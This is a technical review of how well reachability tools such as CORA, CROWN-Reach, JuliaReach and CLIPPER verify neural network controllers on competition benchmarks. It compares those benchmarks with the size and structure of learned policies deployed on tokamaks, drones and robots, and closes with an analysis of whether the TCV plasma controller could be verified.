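The quadrotor's policy receives all twelve state variables and sets the thrust and two torques ten times a second. The aircraft starts within 0.4 of zero in each coordinate of position and velocity. Within the five-second horizon, it has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there.

CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which used 1,024 boxes (eight divisions along each position axis and two along one of the velocities), took 3,466 seconds, about a hundred times as long. CORA was probably faster because its polynomial zonotopes can follow the curved shapes that rotation produces, so it depends less on splitting.

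JuliaReach took ten seconds to complete the proof for the much smaller initial set described earlier, which has a trillionth of the original volume. Simulations indicated that the controller was also correct on the full set, so the obstacle was the imprecision of the enclosure.

Even the full proof covers limited conditions. The three angles and their rates of change start at exactly zero, so the proof does not apply to a quadrotor that starts with a slight tilt. The specification constrains only altitude, so it would allow the aircraft to drift sideways. The equations include no wind, sensor noise or motor delay.

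### The cart and pole

CORA's proof for the cart and pole, which holds only for the reduced initial set described earlier, took 227 seconds. The 500-step horizon is especially demanding because the cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero and must be within 0.001 after 400 steps. The enclosure therefore has to become a hundred times narrower, shrinking by an average of at least 1.15 per cent per step. The true reachable set may shrink faster, but the tool adds approximation error at every step. If this error cancels the controller's contraction, the enclosure never gets small enough. CORA's smaller initial set lowers the required rate only slightly, to about 0.9 per cent per step, but it also reduces the approximation errors.

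### Spacecraft docking

The docking plant is small and linear, but nobody has proved the specification for the full initial set. The speed limit that the spacecraft must obey is

√(vₓ² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(sₓ² + s_y²), with n = 0.001027,

where s is the position relative to the target and v the velocity.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear form of this limit, but a more specific problem is probably how close to the limit the spacecraft can start. It can start 70 metres from the target along both axes while moving at 0.28 metres per second along both. Its speed is then 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, a margin of less than two per cent. If the spacecraft coasted towards the target, it would break the limit in roughly ten seconds. Because the spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, an enclosure that overestimated each component of the thrust by 0.06 newtons for a single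 step would also use up the whole margin.

JuliaReach's partial result supports this explanation. Its developers kept the full range of positions, 36 metres along each axis, but halved the range of starting velocities. That made the margin at the worst starting point 28 times larger, and JuliaReach completed the proof in seven seconds.

The specification cannot be the only cause, though. CORA's enclosure of the spacecraft's position "explodes over time", although simulated trajectories look stable. The enclosure depends only on the plant and policy, so changing the specification would not prevent the explosion. The network may be responsible. It has the most parameters in the competition, and all 512 of its hidden neurons use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that linear bounds cannot match exactly over an interval. On the unicycle, by contrast, only seven of the 500 ReLU neurons caused any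 error in the first pass of Akinwande and colleagues' tool.

The docking and cart-and-pole controllers may well both be safe. In the 2024 competition report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, a statistical tool called GoTube verified the cart and pole from its full initial set and docking from a set with half the original radius. GoTube's results carry 90 per cent confidence, so they are evidence of safety but not proofs.

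### CLIPPER's results in discrete time

CLIPPER did not take part in the competition. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on nine of the twelve benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which are the same as the 2026 benchmarks. They left out VerticalCAS, the double pendulum, and the cart and pole. The nine benchmarks gave 12 instances because some have several controllers.

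CLIPPER handled ten of the twelve instances, all but the quadrotor and spacecraft docking. It certified six of the eight whose specifications hold and computed reachable sets for the four whose specifications fail. CORA handled eight instances, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach four, as did the mixed-integer tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify. CLIPPER's speed advantage over the mixed-integer tools was largest on hard problems. The unicycle, for example, took CLIPPER 79 seconds, OvertPoly more than an hour, and OVERTVerify four and a half hours.

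These results seem to contradict the competition's. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor there, but neither did in this comparison. CORA also failed on attitude control, which it had verified in five seconds. The main reason is that Akinwande and colleagues gave every tool a different plant. They replaced the continuous motion with the straight-line steps described earlier, known as forward Euler steps,

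x(k+1) = x(k) + δf(x(k), u(k)),

where δ is the control period.

Replacing the continuous dynamics with Euler steps can make a true specification false. In the TORA benchmark, a cart oscillates on a spring. Without the small push from the rotating weight, its position x₁ and velocity x₂ would trace a circle. An Euler step of length δ multiplies the circle's radius by √(1 + δ²). With the half-second period of the two reach controllers, the radius grows by a factor of 1.12 per step, or about three over the ten steps. From the second step on, the state is farther from the origin than any point in the goal region, and the controller's push is too weak to bring it back. All four competition tools verified this specification in continuous time, but it fails in discrete time. The single pendulum's specification also holds under sample-and-hold and fails in the Euler version.

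The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of CLIPPER's six certificates. TORA's safety benchmark has a control period of one second and requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2. Under the printed equations,

x₁(3) = 2x₂(1) + 0.1 sin x₃(1),

where x₃ is the angle of the rotating weight. For every starting state, this is below −2.3, so the cart leaves the permitted range at the third step. Akinwande and colleagues nevertheless report that five tools certified the benchmark. They may have used a finer time step in the experiment than the one they printed.

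Adapting the other tools may also have affected their results. CORA and immrax have discrete-time modes, but CROWN-Reach does not, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code to apply the Euler map. They also switched off its search for counterexamples and kept its developers' competition settings, which were meant for continuous motion. With CORA, they lowered one precision setting on the cruise-control benchmark because the published value caused a crash. This careful comparison supports the claim that CLIPPER is the most widely applicable of these tools in discrete time, but it does not show that CLIPPER can verify larger continuous-time loops than CORA.

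### Aircraft collision avoidance

The largest set of networks in any closed-loop analysis covered here comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of turn advisories and compressed it by a factor of 1,000 using 45 neural networks. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,300 parameters, for a total of about 600,000. Only one network runs at a time, selected according to the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude.

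Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed a modified system that rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. They could then find the advisory for each grid point by running the network, which avoided the difficulty of enclosing its outputs. The method works for networks of any size or architecture, but the number of grid points grows so quickly with the number of inputs that it is practical only for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five each.

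Bak and Tran worked backward from every possible near-collision, which they define as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart. They computed exactly which states one second earlier could lead there, and kept those in which the network would issue the advisory that leads there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or they reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range. The analysis has no fixed time horizon and covers the whole operating range instead of a small box of starting states. At the highest closing speed, an encounter lasts about 25 steps.

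The plant model has eight state variables and is much simpler than real flight. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft follows each advisory immediately. Bak and Tran point out that a real system should at least be safe under these ideal conditions, but they found that the original networks, without rounding, allowed collisions. They could prove safety only for the rounded system, and only after restricting the controlled aircraft's speed.

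The model also checks for collisions only once a second. At the highest closing speed, 2,400 feet per second, the aircraft would cross the danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets, as other reachability tools do, could extend the method to continuous time.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) analyzes an ACAS Xu loop over a fixed horizon. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyzes the vertical system over an unlimited horizon. It relies on an earlier proof that a whole range of advisories is safe, so it does not need to analyze the aircraft's motion together with the network. The method proved the networks safe for two advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. It also found an unsafe case in which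 the network first issues a climb advisory and then reverses to a strong descent.

Some of these proofs concern substitutes for the real controllers. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced VerticalCAS and a horizontal counterpart, two open-source examples inspired by early versions of systems in the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu. Parts of that family were still in development and not public at the time. Proofs about VerticalCAS, including those from the competition, do not certify the equipment on an aircraft.

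### Braking from camera images

Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on a camera-based emergency-braking system that Cai, Fan and Bak published in 2025. Its controller, a convolutional network, is far more complicated than any in the competition, but its plant is far simpler, with linear equations and two state variables (the distance to a stationary obstacle and the vehicle's speed). The controller acts 20 times a second and must stop the vehicle before it reaches the obstacle.

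No equations describe everything a camera might see, so the model replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. The generator's inputs are the distance and four random numbers, each within 0.01 of zero and redrawn at every step. Together, the generator and the controller form one network whose outputs a verification tool can bound. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce from those inputs, so it leaves out fog, glare and unfamiliar obstacles unless the generator produces them.

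Cai, Fan and Bak divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They used simulation to find unsafe cells and then tried to prove the others safe, analyzing up to three control steps at once. This took the equivalent of 374 hours on a graphics processor and left 3,868 cells undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. For 1,105 of those, Akinwande and colleagues showed that the vehicle would stop in time through drag alone, even if the controller never braked, so analyzing the network accounted for at most 11. More than a quarter of the original 10,000 cells remained undecided.

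### Do the benchmarks understate what the tools can do?

Tool developers help choose the competition's benchmarks through an online forum open to anyone who registers. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the selection involved compromises that may favor some tools. Participants might also prefer problems close to what they can already handle, since a benchmark that nobody can solve adds little to a competition. The sizes in the table could therefore reflect the choice of problems more than the limits of the methods.

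This objection is convincing for network size. The benchmark networks are all much smaller than those CROWN-Reach's linear bounds can handle. Akinwande and colleagues argue that older tools from control theory are better suited to small controllers with direct access to the state. When CLIPPER could split either a neuron or the state, it always split the state, because most of the error came from the plant equations. So a somewhat larger network might not make the proof much harder on these benchmarks.

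The objection is weaker for the other measures. The cart and pole and the docking problem are still open, and the quadrotor takes CROWN-Reach an hour and forces JuliaReach to discard almost all of the initial set, so the tools could not have handled far longer horizons and wider initial sets. The competition also helps the tools in one respect, because their developers know the problems in advance and can adjust the settings for each. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's developers chose by hand how to divide several initial sets.

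Researchers outside the competition choose plants of similar size. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that contain no neural network and compute each command by a few steps of numerical optimization. Its two plants, each run for up to 50 steps, are a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables, and a cart and pole with four. Twelve dimensions is not a hard limit, since Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for some systems with up to 72. But a high dimension alone does not make a loop comparable to the competition's twelve-dimensional quadrotor, whose proof also has to cover nonlinear motion, 50 uses of the network and a fairly wide range of starting positions and velocities.

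## How large are the neural policies that run on real machines?

Some neural policies that run on real machines are smaller than the networks in the verification competition. One plasma controller on EXL-50U, a tokamak belonging to the Chinese company ENN, has 64 hidden neurons and 1,382 parameters, fewer than the competition's cruise-control network. The other plasma controllers with known layer sizes have between about 39,000 and 200,000 parameters. Robot policies that interpret camera images and written instructions have billions of parameters.

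The table lists learned policies that have controlled physical machines. Parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes, and step counts from the control rate and the length of the longest run. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Machine and task | Hidden layers | Parameters | Inputs | Outputs | Control rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXL-50U, plasma current and position (2026) | 2 × 32 | 1,382 | 3 | 6 | 1 kHz | 650 |
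| DIII-D, fixed plasma shape (2025) | 1 × 256 | 38,674 | 132 | 18 | 4 kHz | 12,000 |
| DIII-D, changing plasma shape (2026) | 2 × 256 | over 103,000 | 146 | – | 4 kHz | – |
| EXL-50U, vertical position (2026) | 4 × 256 | 198,145 | 1 | 1 | 10 kHz | 2,000 |
| TCV, plasma shape (2022) | – | – | magnetic readings | all control coils | 10 kHz | – |
| DIII-D, avoiding tearing instability (2024) | – | – | 5 profiles | 2 | – | – |
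| DIII-D, pressure and transport barriers (2025) | four networks | – | 2 profiles and the heating settings | 3 | 20 Hz | – |
| Swift racing drone (2023) | two-layer network | – | estimated state | 4 | – | – |

The four networks with known layer sizes are all feedforward, so they keep no memory of earlier steps. They come from two teams, one for each machine, so they are a narrow sample.

### Magnetic control of plasmas

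A tokamak holds its plasma in place with magnetic fields, and a controller has to keep adjusting the voltages on the coils. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for this task that is the smallest in the table. Its three inputs are the errors in the plasma's current, horizontal position and vertical position. Its six outputs set the voltages on a central coil and five pairs of outer coils.

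The policy controlled a plasma for 650 milliseconds, although each training run had lasted only 100. EXL-50U normally uses PID controllers, which compute each command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The network reduced the mean error in horizontal position from 16 millimetres to 5, but the plasma current fluctuated more than under PID control.

This policy has some properties that would make verification easier. The simulator that Guo and colleagues used for training has linear equations, and 650 steps is not much more than the 500 of the cart and pole. However, the equations track the currents in all the coils and in the surrounding metal, so the state is much larger than the three numbers the policy receives. A proof would also have to include the PID controller that handled fast vertical stabilization during the experiments. The simulator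 represents that part of the system only roughly, so it predicted vertical motion poorly.

An elongated plasma needs fast vertical control because any vertical displacement grows exponentially. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, report that 38 per cent of 251 recent discharges ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and that vertical displacement caused 77 per cent of these disruptions. They trained a policy to prevent this displacement and used the policy in more than ten discharges. The step count in the table is for a 200-millisecond run and assumes that the machine used the same 10 kHz control rate as their simulation.

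With 198,145 parameters, this is the largest plasma controller of known size, but it maps a single input, the plasma's vertical displacement, to a voltage between −180 and 180 volts. A verification tool could divide the ten-centimetre range used in training into a thousand intervals and bound the network's output on each.

The plant is a much bigger obstacle. Xing and colleagues' full model has 386 state variables, compared with twelve for the largest plants in the competition. It is linear at any given moment, but its coefficients change every ten milliseconds as the plasma evolves. They also derived a model with two state variables for designing a conventional controller. That model would be far easier to verify, but it leaves out part of the dynamics. On the machine, control became visibly worse once the plasma current began to ramp down, which Xing and colleagues attribute to a mismatch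 between the full model and the plant.

The two shape controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, have many more inputs. Conventional shape control on DIII-D reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements and then computes commands for the coils. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced both stages with one network that reads the magnetic sensors and coil currents directly. In one discharge it controlled the plasma for three seconds, or 12,000 steps, 24 times the longest horizon in the competition. A conventional 20 kHz loop helped stabilize the vertical position for part of that time, but switching it off had no visible effect on control.

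In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a larger network to follow changing target shapes even when sensors fail. In each training episode, they disabled about 30 per cent of the magnetic sensors at random. This resembled conditions on DIII-D, where 33 of the 114 sensors were out of use. Each output adds 257 parameters, so the network's total depends on how many outputs it has.

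This robustness came with some loss of accuracy. When Sorokin and colleagues ran both controllers on the same manoeuvres in a separate simulator, DIII-D's existing controller had average shape errors of 1.9 to 2.7 centimetres and the network had errors of 3.4 to 4.5 centimetres. They trained the network at 1 kHz and ran it on the machine at 4 kHz without seeing any drop in performance. However, a proof for the 1 kHz loop would not automatically hold at 4 kHz.

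Networks have a more limited role in some other recent tokamak experiments. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), a network on TCV converts the desired plasma boundary into coil currents. Classical controllers enforce the operating limits, and the system has no explicit real-time feedback on the plasma's shape. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes a system for MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, in which networks help calculate which combinations of coil currents will change a particular feature of the shape. The table also leaves out the WEST tokamak in France, because *Deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on WEST*, by Kerboua-Benlarbi, Nouailletas and colleagues, describes training in a simulator but no run on the machine.

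### Policies that direct other controllers

Some learned policies on DIII-D choose targets and leave the coils and heating equipment to conventional controllers. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues trained one to keep the plasma's pressure high without causing a tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break and energy escapes. Its inputs are five profiles, which show how quantities such as temperature and pressure vary from the plasma's centre to its edge. Its two outputs are the total power of the heating beams and the plasma's triangularity, a measure of its shape. The existing control system converts these into commands for eight beams and the magnetic coils.

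One experiment went wrong because of a limit in this conventional software. Seo and colleagues had trained a cautious version of the policy that often tried to reduce the beam power, but the control system enforced a fixed minimum power that the training had not included. When the power needed to go lower, the policy could not reduce it, and a large instability developed. A proof that covered only the network and the plasma would not have included this limit either.

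*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a software framework for running such policies. One of its applications uses four networks to control plasma pressure and create transport barriers, regions of the plasma that slow the escape of heat. The first network selects one of the other three based on the state of the plasma, and the selected network sets the power of two groups of heating beams and a microwave heating system. A proof would have to cover all three possible choices and any switching between them.

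### Why are the plasma controllers so small?

The time available in each control step limits the size of a policy, but some of these controllers use only a small fraction of that time. The pressure controller on DIII-D computes a command in 0.8 of the 50 milliseconds available. The position controller on EXL-50U takes an average of 0.056 milliseconds and has 1 millisecond available. It needs only about 1,300 multiplications, which a modern processor can perform in roughly a microsecond, so most of its computing time is probably overhead from moving data and starting the calculation.

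The slowest cases matter more than the average, because a late command can destabilize the plasma. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the longest computation took 0.413 milliseconds. They left vertical stabilization to a PID controller because their network was too slow for it. Xing and colleagues nevertheless used a network with 143 times as many parameters for vertical stabilization on the same machine. The number of parameters therefore seems to have mattered less than how the software ran the network.

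Memory can also limit a network's size. Many of the networks in the DIII-D framework are translated into code for the control system by a program called keras2c. Rothstein and colleagues report that this works only for files of up to about 3 megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, such a file could hold about 750,000 parameters, or fewer if it stored them as text. The researchers say that further programming work could solve the memory problem.

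Speed also depends on whether the parameters fit in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. At four bytes each, the parameters of the vertical-position controller occupy about 0.8 megabytes, which fits in the cache of many current processors. Reading them ten thousand times a second requires moving about 8 gigabytes per second. At the same control rate, a network with seven billion parameters stored at two bytes each would require moving 140 terabytes per second, far more than the memory bandwidth of a single graphics processor.

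The number of sensors affects a network's size mainly through the first layer, which needs one weight for each pair of input and neuron. In the fixed-shape controller on DIII-D, the first layer's 132 inputs and 256 neurons require 33,792 weights, or 87 per cent of the network's parameters. The rest of the network is smaller than the controller of the competition's quadrotor.

A separate estimator can make the policy smaller by reducing many measurements to a few numbers. For the position controller on EXL-50U, the estimator is very simple. It calculates the plasma's vertical position Z from four magnetic probes:

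Z = (upper left + upper right − lower left − lower right) / (C × I),

where the words stand for the probes' readings, I is the plasma current and C is a calibration constant. A similar formula gives the horizontal position.

The estimator is still part of the closed loop, so a proof has to include it or assume a bound on its error. Including it would be manageable on EXL-50U, where it consists of a few additions and a division, but much harder for some of the controllers in the DIII-D framework, which receive their profiles from another neural network. The DIII-D shape controllers avoid a separate estimator by using raw measurements, but this gives the policy well over a hundred inputs, compared with at most twelve in the competition.

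### Drones, legged robots and balloons

The racing drone Swift also relies on a separate estimator. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its policy as a two-layer perceptron, a simple feedforward network. One program estimates the drone's motion from the camera and an inertial sensor, while a convolutional network finds the corners of the racing gates. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merges the results into an estimate of the drone's state. The policy uses this estimate, not the camera images, to set the total thrust and three rates of rotation.

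A proof about this policy that assumes perfect state estimates would leave out much of what can go wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues found that errors in both the simulated flight dynamics and the state estimates hurt the drone's performance, so they measured these errors on the real track and added them to the training simulator. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate.

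The drone's plant model is somewhat larger than that of the competition's quadrotor. It has 17 state variables, with three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity, three for rotation rates and four for motor speeds. The model also includes aerodynamic forces and the delay before a motor reaches its commanded speed. The drone's flight is also far more demanding than the quadrotor's short climb, since racing drones exceed 100 kilometres per hour and turn at several times the acceleration of gravity.

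Small networks can control walking robots too. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) controlled the four-legged robot ANYmal with a network that had two hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare and colleagues (2020) steered Loon's balloons with a larger network, which had seven layers of 600 neurons. It made a decision only once every three minutes, so computing time was hardly a constraint.

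### Robot policies with billions of parameters

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and output movement commands for a robot. They need to recognize objects and understand language, so developers usually build them from large models already trained on images and text. OpenVLA, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024, has seven billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. It produces about six commands per second on a high-end desktop graphics card.

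Some developers divide the work between a slow network and a fast one. In 2025 the robotics company Figure described Helix, a controller for humanoid robots that works this way. A network with seven billion parameters interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and a second network with 80 million parameters uses the first one's output to command the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Even the smaller network has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest plasma controller in the table.

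Manganaris and colleagues argue that the growing complexity of robot policies has made new uses possible but also limits confidence in the policies. This convincingly explains the lack of closed-loop proofs for vision-language-action models, whose size alone puts them far beyond what such proofs can cover. It does not explain why plasma controllers lack proofs, since their networks are modest in size and several other parts of the loop are harder to handle in a proof than the network.

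Judging by parameter count alone, verifying networks ten times as large as the largest one verified in the competition would be enough to cover every plasma controller of known size, but OpenVLA would still be more than 30,000 times too large.

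## Could the TCV plasma controller be verified with present tools?

Present tools could prove some useful facts about the TCV controller, but not that it keeps a plasma on target for a full second. The main difficulties are that the plasma has no simple equations, the policy acts ten thousand times in a one-second run, and it has to suppress an instability that grows noticeably between commands. The network's size is a lesser difficulty, although the policy has 266,280 parameters, more than the other plasma controllers of known size and about 13 times as many as the largest network verified in the 2026 competition.

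### The policy

TCV, the Tokamak à Configuration Variable, has 19 control coils that can produce an unusually wide range of plasma shapes. Degrave and colleagues trained a separate policy for each experiment, so the "TCV controller" is a family of networks with the same design. Each was trained in a simulator and run on the machine without changes to its weights. A proof would apply to one of these networks and its sequence of target shapes.

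Every 0.1 milliseconds the policy receives 92 measurements: 34 magnetic fluxes from wire loops, 38 local field strengths from magnetic probes, 19 coil currents, and the difference in current between the two ohmic coils, which drive the current in the plasma. It also receives targets that change over time, but no estimate of the plasma's actual shape. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) lists the targets for a later version with the same basic design, including the plasma current, 32 points on the desired boundary, and the positions of any X-points, where the boundary crosses itself.

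With y for all the inputs, the network computes

h₀ = tanh(LayerNorm(W₀y + b₀)),
hᵢ = ELU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, 2, 3,
u = W₄h₃ + b₄.

Each of the four hidden layers has 256 neurons. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a layer's 256 values, divides by their standard deviation, and then usually applies a learned scale and offset to each value. ELU, a smoother variant of ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative x with eˣ − 1. During training, the last layer produced a mean and a standard deviation for each command, because the learning algorithm explores by adding randomness. On the machine, the policy uses only the mean.

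Degrave and colleagues do not state the total number of inputs, but the parameter count implies it. For n inputs,

256n + 256 + 512 + 3 × 65,792 + 257 × 40 = 266,280,

which gives n = 226. The terms stand for the first layer's weights, its biases, LayerNorm's scale and offset, the three ELU layers and the output layer. The 40 outputs are two for each of 20 actions, the number that Degrave and colleagues gave in the conclusions of a 2023 talk. With 19 actions, one per coil, the equation has no whole-number solution. If LayerNorm had no scale and offset, n would be 228. Either way the targets take up well over a hundred inputs, and the coordinates of the 32 boundary points account for 64 of them.

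Signal processing and logging use half of each control cycle, so the network has to finish within 50 microseconds. Degrave and colleagues compiled it into dedicated code without the weights needed only for exploration, which leaves about 261,000 parameters for a proof to cover. They checked the timing of every compiled policy in a long benchmark. The control computer has a different kind of processor from the training hardware, so a proof about the trained network would need a small allowance for rounding differences in the compiled one.

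### Results on the machine

In the basic test, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy after 87 milliseconds. The policy raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma vertically and moved it 10 centimetres. It then changed the plasma from *limited*, where the boundary touches the wall, to *diverted*, where an X-point sets the boundary. Finally, it reversed this change and reduced the current for a safe shutdown. Between 0.1 and 1.0 seconds, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the boundary.

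Other policies controlled more difficult shapes. One held a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, with errors of 1.2 kiloamperes and 1.6 centimetres. Another produced a "snowflake", in which two X-points lie close together, and a third kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. There is less evidence about how repeatable these results are. Degrave and colleagues ran one policy twice, once with external heating and once without, and it performed similarly in both runs up to the time the heating began.

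### A specification to prove

Degrave and colleagues suggest that a reasonable aim is to control the current to within 5 kiloamperes and the shape to within 2 centimetres. A formal specification could turn these aims into hard limits. For every state in a small set around the handover, and for every plasma resistivity, pressure and current profile in the ranges used in training, it would require the following at all times during the next second:

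- The plasma current stays within 5 kiloamperes of its target.
- The boundary stays within 2 centimetres of each of the 32 target points.
- Every coil current stays within its operating limit.

This specification is stricter than anything the experiments measured, because a root-mean-square error can be low despite short, large deviations. An average error of 0.75 centimetres leaves a fair margin below 2 centimetres. The tall plasma's average of 1.6 centimetres leaves very little, and its policy may well violate the specification at some point on the boundary, in which case no tool could verify the policy.

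Of the quantities in the specification, the policy receives direct measurements only of the coil currents. The plasma current is fairly easy to work out from the magnetic probes, since the field around a loop depends on the current passing through it. The boundary is much harder to determine. After each experiment, Degrave and colleagues reconstructed it with a program called LIUQE, which searches for the plasma current distribution that balances the forces and best fits the measurements. The result typically agrees with a visual reconstruction to about 1 centimetre, so to confirm that the boundary was within the permitted 2 centimetres of its target, the reconstruction would have to place it within about 1 centimetre of the target.

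In a proof, the plasma boundary would come from the model's state instead of measurements. The tool would still have to bound the results of a search for X-points and wall contact at every step, which is much more complicated than checking a quadrotor's altitude.

Verification would also need a bound on sensor noise, because the training simulator adds Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, to the measurements. If the errors are independent, with 92 readings at each of 10,000 steps, at least one reading would be off by more than five standard deviations in about 40% of runs. Readings would exceed a limit of six standard deviations in only about one run in 550, but the wider range would loosen the enclosure at every step.

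### How does it compare with the quadrotor?

The competition's quadrotor is the largest plant there with a complete proof, so it is a natural reference point.

| Measure | Verified quadrotor | TCV policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,347 | 266,280 | 28 |
| Hidden neurons | 192 | 1,024 | 5 |
| Policy inputs | 12 | about 226 | 19 |
| Commands | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| State variables | 12 | about 100 | 8 |
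| Control steps | 50 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Time covered | 5 s | 1 s | 0.2 |

The problem is easier than the ratio for inputs suggests. Degrave and colleagues fixed the targets before each experiment and compiled them into the program, so they are known constants at any given step. Only the 92 measurements are uncertain, about eight times as many values as the quadrotor's policy receives. However, the TCV policy does not observe the currents in the vessel wall, whereas the quadrotor's policy receives the full state without noise.

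The ratio is largest for the number of steps, but computing time alone would not rule out a proof of that length. At the speed of CORA's quadrotor proof, 10,000 steps would take just under two hours. Each step would take longer with a bigger network and plant, and the enclosure of the reachable states would have to stay tight over all 10,000 steps.

### How many variables describe the plasma?

The state dimension in the table is an estimate because it depends on how the simulator represents the plasma. *FGE* (Heiß, Merle and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version of the simulator that Degrave and colleagues used. This version can represent the plasma by electric currents at the points of a grid, and the standard grid for TCV has 28 by 65 points, or 1,820. The rest of the state consists of a few numbers that describe the pressure and current profiles, and the currents in the coils and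 the vessel. In one simulation of a TCV discharge, Heiß and colleagues described the vessel currents with 80 patterns. With these choices, the state has roughly 1,900 variables.

Most of these variables do not evolve independently. FGE assumes that the forces in the plasma always balance, so the currents outside the plasma, together with its profiles, fix the values on the grid. That leaves 100 variables, made up of 19 coil currents, 80 vessel patterns and the total plasma current. The plasma's resistivity and two profile parameters add three unknown constants. One hundred variables is not far above the 72 that Shen and Chou reached with other systems, but FGE finds each new state by iteration, so a tool has no short formula to enclose.

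Near a given equilibrium, FGE can also produce a linear model,

x′ = Ax + Bv, y = Cx + y₀,

where x is the deviation from the equilibrium, v contains the changes in voltage and other inputs, and y contains the measurements. Its size depends mainly on the number of coil and vessel currents, not on the grid. This is a much better form for a proof, since zonotopes pass through linear equations without error.

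Heiß and colleagues compared the linear and full models of a fictitious tokamak by giving its plasma a series of vertical kicks. The results matched almost exactly for small movements, but a significant error appeared when a kick pushed the diverted plasma against the wall. The basic TCV test is designed to switch between limited and diverted plasmas twice, so a single linear model cannot describe it. A proof would need a series of linear models and a guaranteed bound on the error of each, but comparing simulations does not provide such a bound.

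Even a proof for the full FGE model would not cover all of the plant's behavior. The pressure and profile parameters stayed constant within each training run, but external heating raised the pressure partway through one of the real experiments. Coosemans, Fable and colleagues (2026) developed a more complete TCV simulator that combines FGE with a model of transport inside the plasma and includes the machine's control systems.

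### A fast instability

The tall plasma's vertical instability had a growth rate of more than 1.4 kilohertz. Over one control step, an uncorrected displacement grows by a factor of

e^(1,400 × 0.0001) = e^0.14 ≈ 1.15.

An uncorrected displacement of the plasma doubles about every five steps. If a verification tool did not track which commands go with which positions, its enclosure of the possible positions would widen at least this quickly. An initial uncertainty of 1 millimetre would then exceed the 2-centimetre limit after about 2 milliseconds. The basic test was easier, with a growth rate of 150 hertz, or 1.5 per cent per step.

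A one-variable example shows roughly how precise the tool must be. Suppose the policy's commands reduce a displacement by 20 per cent of its size in each step, which turns the 15 per cent growth into a 5 per cent reduction. If the tool overestimates the range of the command's effect by a fraction r, the enclosure changes by a factor of 0.95 + 0.2r, so it shrinks only if r is below one quarter. That seems achievable when the range of states is narrow. The real requirement is probably stricter, because a coil's current takes time to respond to its voltage, and the sensors and power supplies add further delays.

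The high growth rate makes a short proof more informative. Fifty control steps last only 5 milliseconds on TCV, but an uncontrolled displacement would grow about 1,100-fold in that time. A proof that the displacement stays small for 50 steps would therefore show that the policy stabilizes the model's plasma over that period, though this is only 0.5% of a one-second run.

### Which tools accept this network?

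No tool in the 2026 competition lists all of the policy's layer types. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA and CROWN-Reach handle several activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Neither tool's description mentions ELU or LayerNorm, although users can add operations to the software library behind CROWN-Reach. The mixed-integer tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify require ReLU. Akinwande and colleagues place no restriction on the activation functions that CLIPPER can analyze. Researchers sometimes design a problem around this limitation. For *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the α,β-CROWN team replaced a quadrotor's equations with a small network so that ReLU would be the only nonlinear function in the benchmark.

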